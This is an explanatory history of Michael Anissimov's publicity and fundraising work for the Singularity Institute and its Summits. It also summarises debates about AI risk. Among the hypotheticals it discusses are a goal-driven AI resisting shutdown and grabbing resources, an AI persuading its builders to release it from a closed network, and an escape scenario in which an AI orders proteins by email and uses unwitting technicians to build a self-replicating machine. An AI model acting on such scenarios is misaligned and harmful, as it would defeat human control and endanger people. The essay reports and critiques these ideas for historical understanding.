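# Michael Anissimov's publicity work for the Singularity Institute and its Singularity Summits

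## What were the Singularity Institute and its Summits, and what was Anissimov's job?

Michael Anissimov, a blogger and writer on future technology, became media director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2009. SIAI was a small American nonprofit concerned with machines that might one day be smarter than people. Anissimov also helped run its public conference, the Singularity Summit, which SIAI held every year from 2006 to 2012 and then sold. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has since put the new name into its old web pages, so "MIRI" now appears in texts from 2009 and 2010.

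### What the institute wanted and what it feared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded SIAI in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the institute stated on tax forms that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It planned to build this itself. In *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004) described a coming software project to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, beginning with a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself. Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director that March, reported two confirmed team members and was looking for more. SIAI would not start the project until it had proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity.

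That proof was supposed to come from the theory of Friendly AI, SIAI's name for smarter-than-human AI whose goals are built so that it benefits humanity. The hard part is keeping those goals intact when the machine can rewrite its own code. SIAI's representatives told the charity evaluator GiveWell in a February 2011 interview that one of the institute's main research questions was how a system that keeps rewriting itself can still pursue "a constant overall goal" (Karnofsky, 2011).

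SIAI stated its fear most plainly in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). It feared that within the next hundred years somebody would build an advanced AI that could manufacture its own robots. The AI would then displace human civilisation, possibly without meaning to, by using up the carbon, oxygen and physical space that people need to stay alive. SIAI called this an existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk to the survival of the human species. As SIAI used the term, a disaster that threatened 99% of the population would not count.

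In the same newsletter, SIAI dated this argument to its founding, which slightly oversimplifies the history. Timelines dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. In the 2004 bulletin, SIAI still wanted speed as well as safety. It advised accelerating AI to "accelerate the singularity" and protecting the integrity of AI to protect the singularity.

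The argument that a clever machine could become an unstoppable one rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent systems design still more intelligent successors. SIAI made this idea the centre of its December 2010 fundraising appeal, MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), and wrote that the result could change the world as much as the arrival of human intelligence had, "for better or for worse". Yudkowsky traced the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. People use intelligence to make technology; if they (or their machines) then use technology to raise intelligence, each gain makes the next one easier. Bailey's *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), in the magazine Reason, reported an illustration about speed that Yudkowsky gave at the 2007 Summit. A year has about 31 million seconds, so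 a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only what such a mind could do once it existed, not whether the feedback loop would happen.

### One word for two ideas

In the 2004 bulletin, SIAI defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". The definition included no date and no claim about the pace of progress. SIAI listed AI as one route, along with brain–computer interfaces, genetic engineering, and scanning a brain to emulate it on a computer.

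Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the Summits' best-known speaker, used "Singularity" to mean a period of extremely fast technological growth. In Bailey's summary of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), exponential progress in information technology brings about the Singularity before 2050. AIs do not take over the world in this account, because humans will by then have added so much machine intelligence to themselves that they have in effect become the AIs.

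Yudkowsky knew that people used "Singularity" to mean different things. During the month of the 2007 Summit or shortly before it, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the talk about it into three schools. Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much to expect. Its strong form adds that the curves are smooth enough to use for predictions. The Event Horizon school goes back to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a future with minds greater than ours. The Intelligence Explosion was Good's idea and SIAI's chief concern. Yudkowsky told the Summit audience that the three neither imply nor require one another, though they do support one another.

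Some criticisms apply much more to one of these ideas than to another. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, pointed out at the same Summit that world economic output and life expectancy had grown at fairly steady rates for a century, with no sign of acceleration. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology, and that output figures don't capture how much better the products have become. This exchange matters a good deal for Accelerating Change but hardly bears on the intelligence explosion, which needs one machine that can improve itself and doesn't depend on how fast everything else grows.

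The two meanings also lead to different feelings about the future. If people merge with their machines, as Kurzweil expected, there is no separate mind to fear. If somebody builds a separate mind, the outcome depends on its goals, and so on work that has to be finished beforehand. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009), a Forbes article on the 2009 Summit, combined the two meanings by defining the Singularity as the moment when machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses" the human kind. In the article, Kurzweil, the Summit's star, looks forward to brain implants, while Michael Vassar, president of SIAI, the host, predicts that people after the Singularity will be as powerless as jellyfish are now. A reader new to the subject would have had trouble telling that the two men were describing different events.

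### The seven Summits

MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a page with the programmes of all seven years, says that about 25 speakers appeared at each Summit over two days, though the first, in 2006, lasted one day and had fewer speakers. AI risk was one subject among many. The 2010 programme included a panel on general intelligence with Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Shane Legg, a talk on a mouse that regenerates tissue, and the magician James Randi speaking on scientific consensus. SIAI held a smaller extra Summit in Salt Lake City in 2011, which Louie (2011) listed among the year's accomplishments in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. The main series ran as follows.

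| Year | City and venue | Attendance | Source of the figure | Among the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford, Stanford University | — | — | Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter |
| 2007 | San Francisco, Palace of Fine Arts | about 600 | Bailey | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| 2008 | San Jose | — | — | Vernor Vinge, Esther Dyson, Cynthia Breazeal |
| 2009 | New York, 92nd Street Y | more than 800 | Myers | David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram, Peter Thiel |
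| 2010 | San Francisco | over 600 | MIRI | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Randi |
| 2011 | New York | more than 900 | Louie | Max Tegmark, Tyler Cowen, Ken Jennings |
| 2012 | San Francisco, Nob Hill Masonic Center | — | — | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Temple Grandin |

The 2010 Summit in San Francisco was probably smaller than the 2009 Summit in New York. Myers reported more than 800 people in 2009, and the institute claimed "over 600" for 2010. *SIAI* (2011), an outside supporter's review of the institute's tax filings, says that 2010 was "purported to be the largest conference so far", which conflicts with these figures unless "largest" referred to something other than attendance. The institute's number deserves more weight because it appeared four months after the event in a fundraising appeal, where the institute had every reason to give the most impressive honest figure. The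 reviewer took attendance estimates from the tax filings but did not yet have one for 2010, so the remark must rest on another source, perhaps people at the institute.

SIAI's general descriptions of the conference also overstated attendance somewhat. According to the MIRI page, the Summit "regularly attracts over 800" people. A description of the institute that IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, circulated before a visit by SIAI staff puts attendance at about 1,000. Of the four years with attendance figures in the table, two are around 600 and none reaches 1,000.

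### From volunteer to media director

Anissimov came to SIAI as a volunteer around 2002. In 2003 he gave a talk for the institute at Transvision, a transhumanist conference at Yale, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia article. (Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing.) On 7 April 2004 SIAI made him its advocacy director. Emerson's bulletin called him "one of the more prominent voices in the singularity community" and said he would represent SIAI at important conferences, reach out to communities and individuals, and write pieces explaining its mission to a wider audience.

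Anissimov had his own following by then, or soon would. The 2004 bulletin links to his personal site, Accelerating Future. In *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, Danaylov (2010) dated the blog of that name to 2006 and credited it with over six million visits. According to Cobb's (2009) show notes for *October 21, 2009 Episode*, Anissimov also co-founded the Immortality Institute, a group opposed to involuntary death, and Kurzweil quoted him several times in *The Singularity Is Near*.

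Anissimov became media director in early 2009, during a change in leadership. Emerson left, and on 16 February Vassar announced in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009) that he had taken over as president. Timelines lists Anissimov's hiring in the same months but notes that it is unclear whether he had left SIAI since 2004 or simply changed jobs.

No description of the new post is as detailed as that of the 2004 one, so its duties have to be inferred from what he did. According to Danaylov's introduction, Anissimov talked informally with reporters at The New York Times, New Scientist, the Financial Times and The Guardian, and briefed representatives of organisations such as the US Navy. He did this partly for SIAI and partly for the Lifeboat Foundation, another group concerned with catastrophic risks, where he was fundraising director for North America. He also gave interviews about the Summit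 and did a little research, writing a 2009 conference paper with four co-authors on how to forecast AI. SIAI still called him its media director in a December 2012 newsletter item about his blog replies to two critics, P. Z. Myers and Kevin Kelly. He was not the contact for every press enquiry, since a Singularity Institute (2009) press release for that year's Summit gives Vassar's name and telephone number.

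It is also unclear on what terms Anissimov worked. Karnofsky's notes from February 2011 list Amy Willey, Vassar, Yudkowsky and the researcher Anna Salamon as SIAI's full-time employees, but not Anissimov. An oversight is possible but not very likely, since Karnofsky later explained, in the comments under Louie's appeal, that both Willey and Vassar had sent corrections before publication. But the list covers only full-time staff, so his absence does not show that he was unpaid. He could have been part-time or on contract, which would fit with his second post at Lifeboat. According to Timelines, he left in January 2013, and he later helped to set up More Right, a website for neoreaction, a right-wing political philosophy.

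### How much of the Summit was his

Biographies of Anissimov credit him with more than publicity work, saying that he co-created the concept of the Summit in 2005, at the age of 21, and served as its cofounder and director. Other accounts of the founding do not include him. MIRI's page names the founders as the institute itself, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and Yudkowsky is elsewhere listed as a founder with Kurzweil and Thiel. Timelines attributes the start of the Summit to Emerson's leadership, and Emerson did help to open the first two. Modha, an IBM researcher who spoke at the 2008 Summit, thanked the organisers in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008* (2009), "most notably" Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein and Jonas Lamis.

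None of this disproves the 2005 story. Anissimov was SIAI's advocacy director in 2004 and may well have taken part in the conversations that led to the conference, which the loose phrase "co-created the concept" could describe. But his own biographies are the only sources for the claim. "Director" is harder to accept, because other people were in charge in the years for which there is good evidence.

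The *Michael Anissimov* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, makes the more modest claim that he "co-organized the Singularity Summit from 2009 to 2012". This is weaker as independent evidence because he almost certainly wrote the entry's two original sentences himself. The edit history shows that an account named Michael_Anissimov added 202 characters, exactly the length of those sentences.

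Outside evidence supports Anissimov's claim that he helped to organise the Summits, at least for 2009. Cobb interviewed him and Vassar together that October as organisers of the Summit, although the show notes describe Vassar as the one "responsible for the organization" of it. Timelines lists Willey as executive producer for 2010 to 2012. When SIAI said goodbye to the conference in its December 2012 newsletter, it thanked everyone who had taken part, "especially" Vassar and "Summit organizer Amy Willey". Anissimov's name appears further down, in the item about his blog posts. He probably helped to organise the Summits of those years, as he wrote, but under Vassar and Willey.

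## How did Anissimov present the Summits and the institute's mission to the press and the public?

SIAI announced the 2009 and 2010 Summits in unsigned press releases. Tom McCabe (2009), a colleague of Anissimov's at SIAI, circulated the first, *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. Anissimov was media director when both releases went out and may have written them, but no source names the author. They are therefore evidence of the institute's message, and evidence of Anissimov's own message has to come from what he signed or said in interviews.

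### What the press releases told people

In 2009 SIAI's publicity led with the famous names of Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Thiel. It described the Summit as a conference on "increasing intelligence and accelerating change" but never defined the Singularity. It also quoted Kurzweil, who said that each year's conference was better than the last "as we get closer to the Singularity". Anyone who knew the word only from Kurzweil's books would have had no reason to think SIAI meant something else by it.

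The release mentions danger only in half a sentence near the middle, where SIAI describes itself as a nonprofit that studies "the benefits and risks of advanced technologies", without naming AI as one of those technologies. The words "artificial intelligence" occur only once, in the name of the Swiss laboratory where one of the speakers worked. SIAI profiled eight speakers but left out Yudkowsky, although KurzweilAI (2009), Kurzweil's news site, had listed him on the programme two days earlier. Vassar told the site that the Summit would expand to cover consciousness, life extension, quantum computing, brain–machine interfaces, forecasting and the future of the scientific method.

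The 2010 release, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), does define "Singularity". SIAI opened by asking whether brain implants might one day boost human intelligence, or somebody might build an AI "smarter than Einstein". It then credited Vinge with calling such an event a Singularity, and mentioned the feedback between intelligence and technology. This is much closer to the institute's own idea than anything in the 2009 text. But SIAI quoted Vinge only on how sudden the change would be and did not mention survival, though his paper is subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*.

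Kurzweil and the magician James Randi led the 2010 speakers, and the theme was raising human intelligence, which Vassar called "the other route to the Singularity". SIAI's publicity described smarter rats, mice that regrow limbs, wearable computers and realistic robots. The closest it came to a worry about AI was its description of a planned talk by Irene Pepperberg, who studies parrots, on the ethics of creating intelligent life "less powerful than ourselves". SIAI's own concern was AI more powerful than humans, but it did not mention the panel with Yudkowsky and Legg.

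Chris Peterson reprinted the release for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, in *Join us at Singularity Summit, Aug. 14-15 on intelligence augmentation* (2010), and disclosed that she was an SIAI advisor. She expected up to 1,100 people, but SIAI later claimed "over 600".

### What Anissimov said himself

Anissimov's main outlet was his blog, Accelerating Future. According to Danaylov, its posts had reached the front pages of Digg and Reddit, two sites where users vote on links. He also answered ten questions for Popular Science, and his Vimeo account had videos of Summit talks. His informal conversations with reporters are harder to assess because the biography that mentions them lists newspapers but no articles.

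Danaylov interviewed Anissimov for a podcast in June 2010, about six weeks before that year's Summit. By Danaylov's summary, Anissimov talked about his early interest in technology and how much it could improve people's lives, his belief that the Singularity is the biggest challenge facing humanity, SIAI, and the coming conference.

He was blunter in a January 2011 blog post called "Yes, The Singularity is the Biggest Threat to Humanity". The post spread quickly among science bloggers. *Around the Web* (2011), a list of links on Razib Khan's blog, included it by 18 January, and within days at least two other writers had quoted it at length to argue about it.

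In the post, Anissimov first argued that intelligence is the strongest force we know of, so a greater intelligence would control the fate of a lesser one, as modern humans did with other hominids. (Greg Fish quoted this passage in World of Weird Things' *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011) without naming the post, but it is very probably the same one.) Anissimov then wrote that an advanced AI could copy itself onto any available computer, work without sleep, improve its own design, run automated experiments and invent machines that build more of themselves (quoted at length in Munkittrick's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, 2011).

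Humans are fragile, and a change in the atmosphere or a shift of a few dozen degrees in surface temperature would kill us all. The AI could cause such a change while pursuing some other goal, without hating anybody, "simply by not taking our preferences into account". People naturally care about one another's preferences, but a machine would do so only if somebody did the hard work of building in that concern.

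As a remedy, in the passage quoted in Futurismic's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Singularity*, Anissimov called for AIs to have goal systems that carry over common-sense human morality, built in from the start. This is a plain description of Friendly AI. He admitted that it would be difficult, "but the likely alternative is extinction". As an illustration, he pointed out that humans probably wipe out thousands of species a year while pursuing unrelated aims.

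None of these passages gives a date for advanced AI, and the argument doesn't depend on one. It does depend on AI becoming powerful quickly. An indifferent machine threatens human survival only if it is also very powerful, and Anissimov asserted that the first really advanced AI "will be superintelligent". A reader who doubted the intelligence explosion could accept everything he wrote about human fragility and machine morals and still think extinction unlikely.

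### Off switches, hands and nannies

Fish, who writes software, disagreed with most of it. He thought the prehistory was out of date, since modern humans interbred with Neanderthals as well as outcompeting them. He also complained that "superhuman" always seemed to mean doing what humans do, only faster, which he thought a poor measure of intelligence. He mainly criticized a passage Anissimov had quoted from the AI theorist Stephen Omohundro, who argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and grab resources unless its makers took special care, because of "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems".

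Fish thought this was backwards, and that it would take special care to make a robot that *could* resist. An ordinary program runs on top of layers of other software and has no information about the machine's power switch unless a programmer supplies it. Fish was right about the programs he had in mind, but Omohundro's argument concerns systems that model the world and plan ahead. Such a system can infer that it will win no chess games while switched off, so nobody has to program it to resist.

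Anissimov could have made that reply. Someone Fish addressed as "Michael", presumably Anissimov, did comment, but asked only whether AIs would never surpass humans, "not in a million years". When Fish called the question meaningless, he asked Fish to suppose that he and his friends had built a machine able to conquer everyone. Fish refused to grant this without technical details. A commenter called Brett came closer to an answer, suggesting that an AI trying to find every possible victory in chess might decide it needed the energy and industry people were using.

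Kyle Munkittrick, a Discover magazine blogger who said he had once believed in the Singularity, raised the more practical question of how an AI would act in the physical world. He argued that an AI kept on a closed network would be trapped there, and that one that escaped would still depend on people to run the power stations and factories, so killing them would destroy it too. He thought it absurd that the scientists who built an AI would let it talk them into releasing it, and pointed out that the few people it fooled could not give it an automated economy anyway.

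This is a better objection than Fish's because it identifies a missing step. Anissimov's list goes from copying software to self-replicating robots without explaining who builds the first robot. SIAI had already published an answer in an essay called *Why Work Toward the Singularity*. In its scenario, the AI works out how to design artificial proteins, emails orders to laboratories that make them, and has the results mixed together to form a tiny machine that can build better machines. This would require some money and a few technicians who don't know what they are helping to build, and the proteins might not work the first time.

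Anissimov discussed remedies again in an April 2011 interview for H+ Magazine, a transhumanist web magazine, with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been SIAI's director of research in 2009. In the introduction to a later collection, *Between Ape and Artilect*, Goertzel (2013) explained that he had conducted his interviews by email and then edited them into a single conversation, so Anissimov's answers were considered rather than off the cuff.

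Anissimov's main complaint was that people underestimate superintelligence. He argued that they imagine humanity stands at a natural peak, a delusion he blamed on religious ideas, when humans are really among the stupidest species that could have started a civilisation. The argument has some merit, since several earlier hominids made tools but never built cities, and a species that slowly evolves past the threshold for civilisation will probably not be far above it at first. But it is a large claim to base on the only species known to have built a civilisation.

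He also asked whether Goertzel would rather have an AI based on Hitler or on Gandhi. The question makes it easy to see why an AI's goals matter, but it understates SIAI's fear, because both men had recognisably human goals and the machine in Anissimov's January post might not.

Anissimov and Goertzel disagreed about a halfway measure that Goertzel called an "AI Nanny". Goertzel (2012) described it as a machine with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, which would prevent the Singularity or delay it until people understood how to bring it about safely. Goertzel was sure he could design one that worked properly. Anissimov was right to challenge that confidence, because a nanny powerful enough to hold back everyone else's AI would itself need trustworthy goals. Goertzel's best argument is that the nanny would be easier to design because its goals would not have to survive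 endless rewriting of its own code.

### The argument with Kevin Kelly

Anissimov's most detailed public argument was about speed. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, had attacked SIAI's protein scenario in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. Kelly granted that machines could become as smart as people, probably smarter, and possibly before 2045. He imagined the world recognising such a machine on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

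Kelly's reason was that discovery takes more than intelligence. Nobody can learn how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. The rest must come from experiments. Those on living things take days, months or years, and a smarter scientist can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times cleverer would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations run faster than living things, but somebody has to check them against real organisms at the speed those organisms live. Kelly told his readers to relax, and called the belief that thought alone solves problems "thinkism".

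Anissimov replied four years later with *Think Twice*, a long essay that another blog reposted in January 2013. He split the dispute into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether anyone can gather that data faster.

Anissimov argued that smarter minds need less evidence to make discoveries. He pointed to discoveries that people could have made much earlier. The ancients had the materials for hot-air balloons, and lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anybody built a microscope. (He seems to misdate his inoculation example, placing a text from "8th century India" at around 750 BC, which makes the delay before vaccination far too long.) He also cited an experiment in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits of information. He suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten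 experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

The Napoleon example supports less than he wanted. People can recognise that face from so little new data because they have already seen Napoleon's portrait and thousands of other faces. Kelly's complaint was that the biology of ageing does not have such earlier data yet.

Anissimov was stronger on the second question. He named four ways to get results sooner: run experiments faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose better experiments. Drug researchers already had a machine that tested 1,536 compounds at the same time, using 23 nanolitres of each. He argued that an AI could fill warehouses with such machines and copy itself into a huge research staff that never got tired. He cited the Second World War as a human precedent, roughly estimating that innovation ran three or four times faster then than before.

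Scientists spend much of their time waiting for money, equipment and one another, and they could run many of their sequential experiments side by side, so Kelly was wrong to picture research as stuck at a fixed pace. Anissimov also found a gap in the example of ageing. If doctors could repair damage faster than it builds up, they might not need to understand the cell completely.

But running tests in parallel does not make any single test shorter. If a treatment takes a month to show its effect, testing 1,536 treatments at once will also take a month. When each experiment depends on the result of the last, the months add up, and only better insight can reduce the number of experiments. The four methods therefore depend heavily on the claim about insight, for which his evidence was weakest. He also did not explain how to do without a collider. When he posted the essay on LessWrong, one reader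 of *Think Twice* raised the collider case and added that as civilisation speeds up, its slowest parts will hold it back.

Anissimov's other main argument, about the speed of thought, both supports and weakens his case. Like Yudkowsky at the 2007 Summit, he imagined a mind faster than ours, in his case ten million times faster. To that mind, an experiment that lasts a day would feel like more than 27,000 years of waiting. It would have ample time to plan the next experiment, but the cell being studied would react no faster. Anissimov proposed simulating whatever parts of nature experiments had already confirmed, though he conceded that confirming them would still require physical tests.

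He also grew more confident as he went on. Midway through, he wrote that nobody could say with high confidence whether a superintelligence would achieve indefinite lifespans, and offered 10% as the sort of tentative figure one might start from. By the end, he wrote that superintelligences "will quickly dissolve" the difficulties of biology. He hadn't justified that stronger claim, and didn't need it to answer Kelly's certainty.

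Kelly and Anissimov were closer than they sounded. Kelly hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly and denied only that the results would be instant, while Anissimov spoke of transformation within years or even months. Kelly's advice to relax doesn't follow from his argument, even if he was right about cells. An AI that needed five years to become dangerous would still be dangerous, and "thinkism" has no bearing on whether its goals would be good. Anissimov could have pressed this point, but he spent nearly the whole essay on how powerful a superintelligence would be. He came to the danger only in the last paragraph, where he wrote that "we want it on our side" and promised an end to scarcity, war and disease if it was.

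His reply to the biologist P. Z. Myers, from about the same time, was more modest. Myers had written that whole brain emulation, copying a brain's workings into a computer, can't work. According to the Singularity Institute, Anissimov agreed with Myers about scanning a living brain with current technology, but objected that the idea covers many other ways of scanning. His objection shows that Myers' conclusion was too broad, but leaves open whether any of the other methods would succeed.

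### The Summit's message and his own

The danger that Anissimov stressed in his own writing appeared in the Summit's press releases only as one vague phrase in 2009, and not at all in 2010. Part of the reason must be that the releases had to sell tickets and most of the speakers worked on other things. Those reasons don't explain why SIAI left Yudkowsky out of both releases. The institute also discussed the danger openly elsewhere, as in its December 2010 appeal to donors. Without knowing who wrote the releases, we can't tell whether Anissimov chose the softer message, argued against it or had no say.

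In a comment quoted by The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, Anissimov wrote that he always stressed "that technology fails" and that great risks would follow. The journal's writer accused him, along with Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil, of running "a sort of disinformation campaign." The writer argued that their talk of caution let other transhumanists enjoy the technology with a clear conscience. As evidence, the writer described a post in which Anissimov cheered the idea of deliberately warming the planet, which he later deleted over the possibility of a catastrophic release of methane.

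The charge of "disinformation" is unfair, because Anissimov put "Biggest Threat to Humanity" in a headline. But the episode does show him praising a vast project before he had thought about how it might go wrong. The critic also noticed that Anissimov never considered whether the enterprise might be a mistake. In the January 2011 passages and the reply to Kelly, he always proposes building the machine with the right goals and does not discuss not building it.

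## How did the Summits and Anissimov's appeals bring in money?

The Summit at first cost SIAI money and later became a modest source of income. Most of SIAI's funding still came from donations, a large share of them from a few wealthy supporters. Judging from signed posts, Anissimov seems to have asked for donations while colleagues sold the tickets.

### From free admission to $685

The first Summit, in 2006, cost about $110,000, all of which came from SIAI and its sponsors. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) offered tickets at $50, with two lunches and a reception included. He explained that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars, but SIAI wanted a large audience to raise awareness. Brandon Reinhart, the supporter who reviewed the institute's tax filings in *SIAI*, was therefore mistaken when he wrote that admission stayed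 free until 2008.

Ticket sales covered perhaps half the cost of the 2007 Summit. Reinhart found a cost of $101,577 in the filings, and a commenter under *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), Yudkowsky's announcement of the next conference, put ticket sales at $50,000. Even that may be too high, since it would take a thousand buyers at $50 each and Bailey reported an audience of about 600. Yudkowsky warned readers that registration now cost "actual money", because earlier Summits had succeeded with the media but not as fundraisers. (Reinhart cites this post, which probably explains his mistake.) According to another commenter, Thiel and other donors would add two dollars for every dollar spent on registration, so SIAI would receive three times the price of each ticket.

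The 2010 Summit cost $485 for those who registered by 1 July, $585 for the rest of that month and $685 from 1 August, according to *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation* (McCabe, 2010). Students paid $100 less. Anyone could get a further $100 off for each non-student they referred who paid full price.

McCabe pointed out that a student who found four such buyers before the end of June could attend free. The student discount brings $485 down to $385, and the four referrals are worth $400. SIAI would collect $1,940 from the four buyers and give up $385, a commission of about 20%. It could afford this because an extra guest in a 1,100-seat ballroom costs little. Big discounts weren't new, either. In *The Singularity*, a post on his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson relayed Vassar's offer that anyone who mentioned the blog could register for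 the 2009 Summit at half price.

### What the conference earned

For 2009, SIAI reported $194,686 in revenue from the conference and $432,139 in gifts, so the conference supplied about 31% of the combined total. That total is close to the $631,794 in gross receipts that Willey reported to Karnofsky by email. Figures for the later years come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an online digest of the institute's tax filings. It lists revenue from "program services", and Reinhart wrote in 2011 that this revenue came entirely from the Summit. The totals for 2011 and 2012 may also include fees from the rationality camps that SIAI had begun to run.

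| Year | Conference or programme revenue | Gifts | Conference or programme share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $194,686 | $432,139 | 31% |
| 2010 | $158,891 | $756,002 | 17% |
| 2011 | $282,134 | $664,211 | 30% |
| 2012 | $295,086 | $1,006,055 | 23% |

At least 600 people attended, so the 2010 revenue was at most $265 per person, far below the cheapest advertised price. Speakers and reporters presumably got in free, and many others must have used discounts. SIAI may also have recorded some ticket money as gifts, because McCabe told buyers that a ticket was a tax-deductible donation.

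These figures are revenue, before the large costs of holding a conference in a large hotel. SIAI told Karnofsky in February 2011 that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive". Reinhart first judged that it was roughly breaking even, then wrote that it had produced a surplus in 2010. But he hadn't yet seen the 2010 tax return, so he probably heard this from SIAI too, and it isn't independent confirmation. ProPublica doesn't list the Summit's costs separately. A small surplus is plausible, but nobody outside the institute seems to have checked it.

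A small surplus is also hard to reconcile with McCabe's sales pitch that "almost all" of the ticket price supported SIAI's research and academic work. If the Summit barely covered its costs, most of the ticket money paid for the Summit. His claim could be true of one extra ticket, sold after SIAI had already paid for the ballroom, but not of tickets in general. His tax advice was doubtful too, since US law normally lets donors deduct only the amount they pay above the value of what they receive.

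The Singularity Institute may have made more by selling the Summit than it took in from any single year of running it. Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, bought the conference in late 2012. The institute told supporters that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, but did not mention the price. According to ProPublica's digest, the institute took in $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after none in 2010 or 2011. The digest does not itemise these sales, but the Summit probably accounts for a good part of them.

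### The December 2010 appeal

Anissimov posted SIAI's main appeal of winter 2010 on the institute's blog. It announced a matching challenge in which Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software startup, promised to match each gift up to a total of $125,000. Anissimov wrote as "we", and colleagues may have helped with the text.

He began by asking whether readers were interested in "optimal philanthropy", which he defined as getting the greatest expected benefit for humanity from each dollar. Expected benefit is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. If a gift of *D* dollars lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *p*, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth *V*, the expected benefit per dollar is *pV/D*. When *V* is the whole future of humanity, this can exceed the expected benefit per dollar of an ordinary charity even if *p* is tiny.

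Anissimov next discussed the intelligence explosion, which could go well or badly. He wrote only that smarter-than-human intelligence "has the potential" to set one off. Tallinn, whom he quoted, was much more certain that humanity would lose its dominance to machines "this century" and said it had only one chance to get the change right. Neither man gave a probability, so a reader trying to answer the opening question had none to use in the calculation.

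Anissimov then wrote that working towards a good outcome offered "an extraordinary chance to make a difference". Most of the case depends on this claim, but he gave no argument for it. Even when the stakes are high, people may not know how to improve the odds, and work on a dangerous technology can also make them worse.

Finally, Anissimov said the Singularity Institute existed to do this work through research, the Summit and public education. As evidence, he listed visiting fellows who stayed for two or three months, a resident faculty that had grown from three people to four, a first draft of a book on rationality, and over a dozen presentations at half a dozen conferences. This was a respectable year for a small nonprofit, but he listed only activities, not results on how to make an AI friendly. He also didn't compare the institute with any other charity, which a donor looking for the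 greatest benefit per dollar would need.

Such a donor would also ask what SIAI would do with the next dollar. In February 2011, a few weeks after the drive ended, SIAI told Karnofsky that it had no immediate plans for using more funding. It liked to have a slight surplus in case a good opportunity or recruit came along, and it thought a full project to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Building a reserve is a sensible reason to raise money, but it is much less exciting than the reason Anissimov had given.

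Donors gave the full $125,000, and Tallinn and Evans matched it, for a total of $250,000, according to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011). Based on the tax filings on ProPublica, that equaled 26% of SIAI's expenses for 2011 ($955,744), the year the money was meant for, and 39% of its expenses for 2010 ($644,669). By SIAI's own rough estimate of $500,000 a year, it would have covered half a year. It's also unclear how much of the matching money SIAI would have received anyway, since Evans had been giving to it for a long time.

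### Karnofsky's objection

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, agreed with much of this argument. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think SIAI was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

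In the comments, he said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. But he objected to donating for the sake of a huge hypothetical benefit when all he knew about its probability was that it seemed very low. He called this Pascal's Mugging, after Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens unimaginable harm. It also bothered him that most arguments for existential risk charities would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world or the charity's staff and plans.

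Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied that you can be unsure of a probability and still be sure that it is above some small minimum. He believed that a lifetime of effective donations could lower existential risk by one in a billion, though he admitted he couldn't show it. With about seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average. A generous donor could probably save more through an ordinary health charity, so Beckstead's figure favours existential risk charities only for people who also count future generations. Knowing that the risk is above some minimum also doesn't help SIAI's case much, because you can be confident that AI has at least a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and still have no idea whether SIAI is making that less likely.

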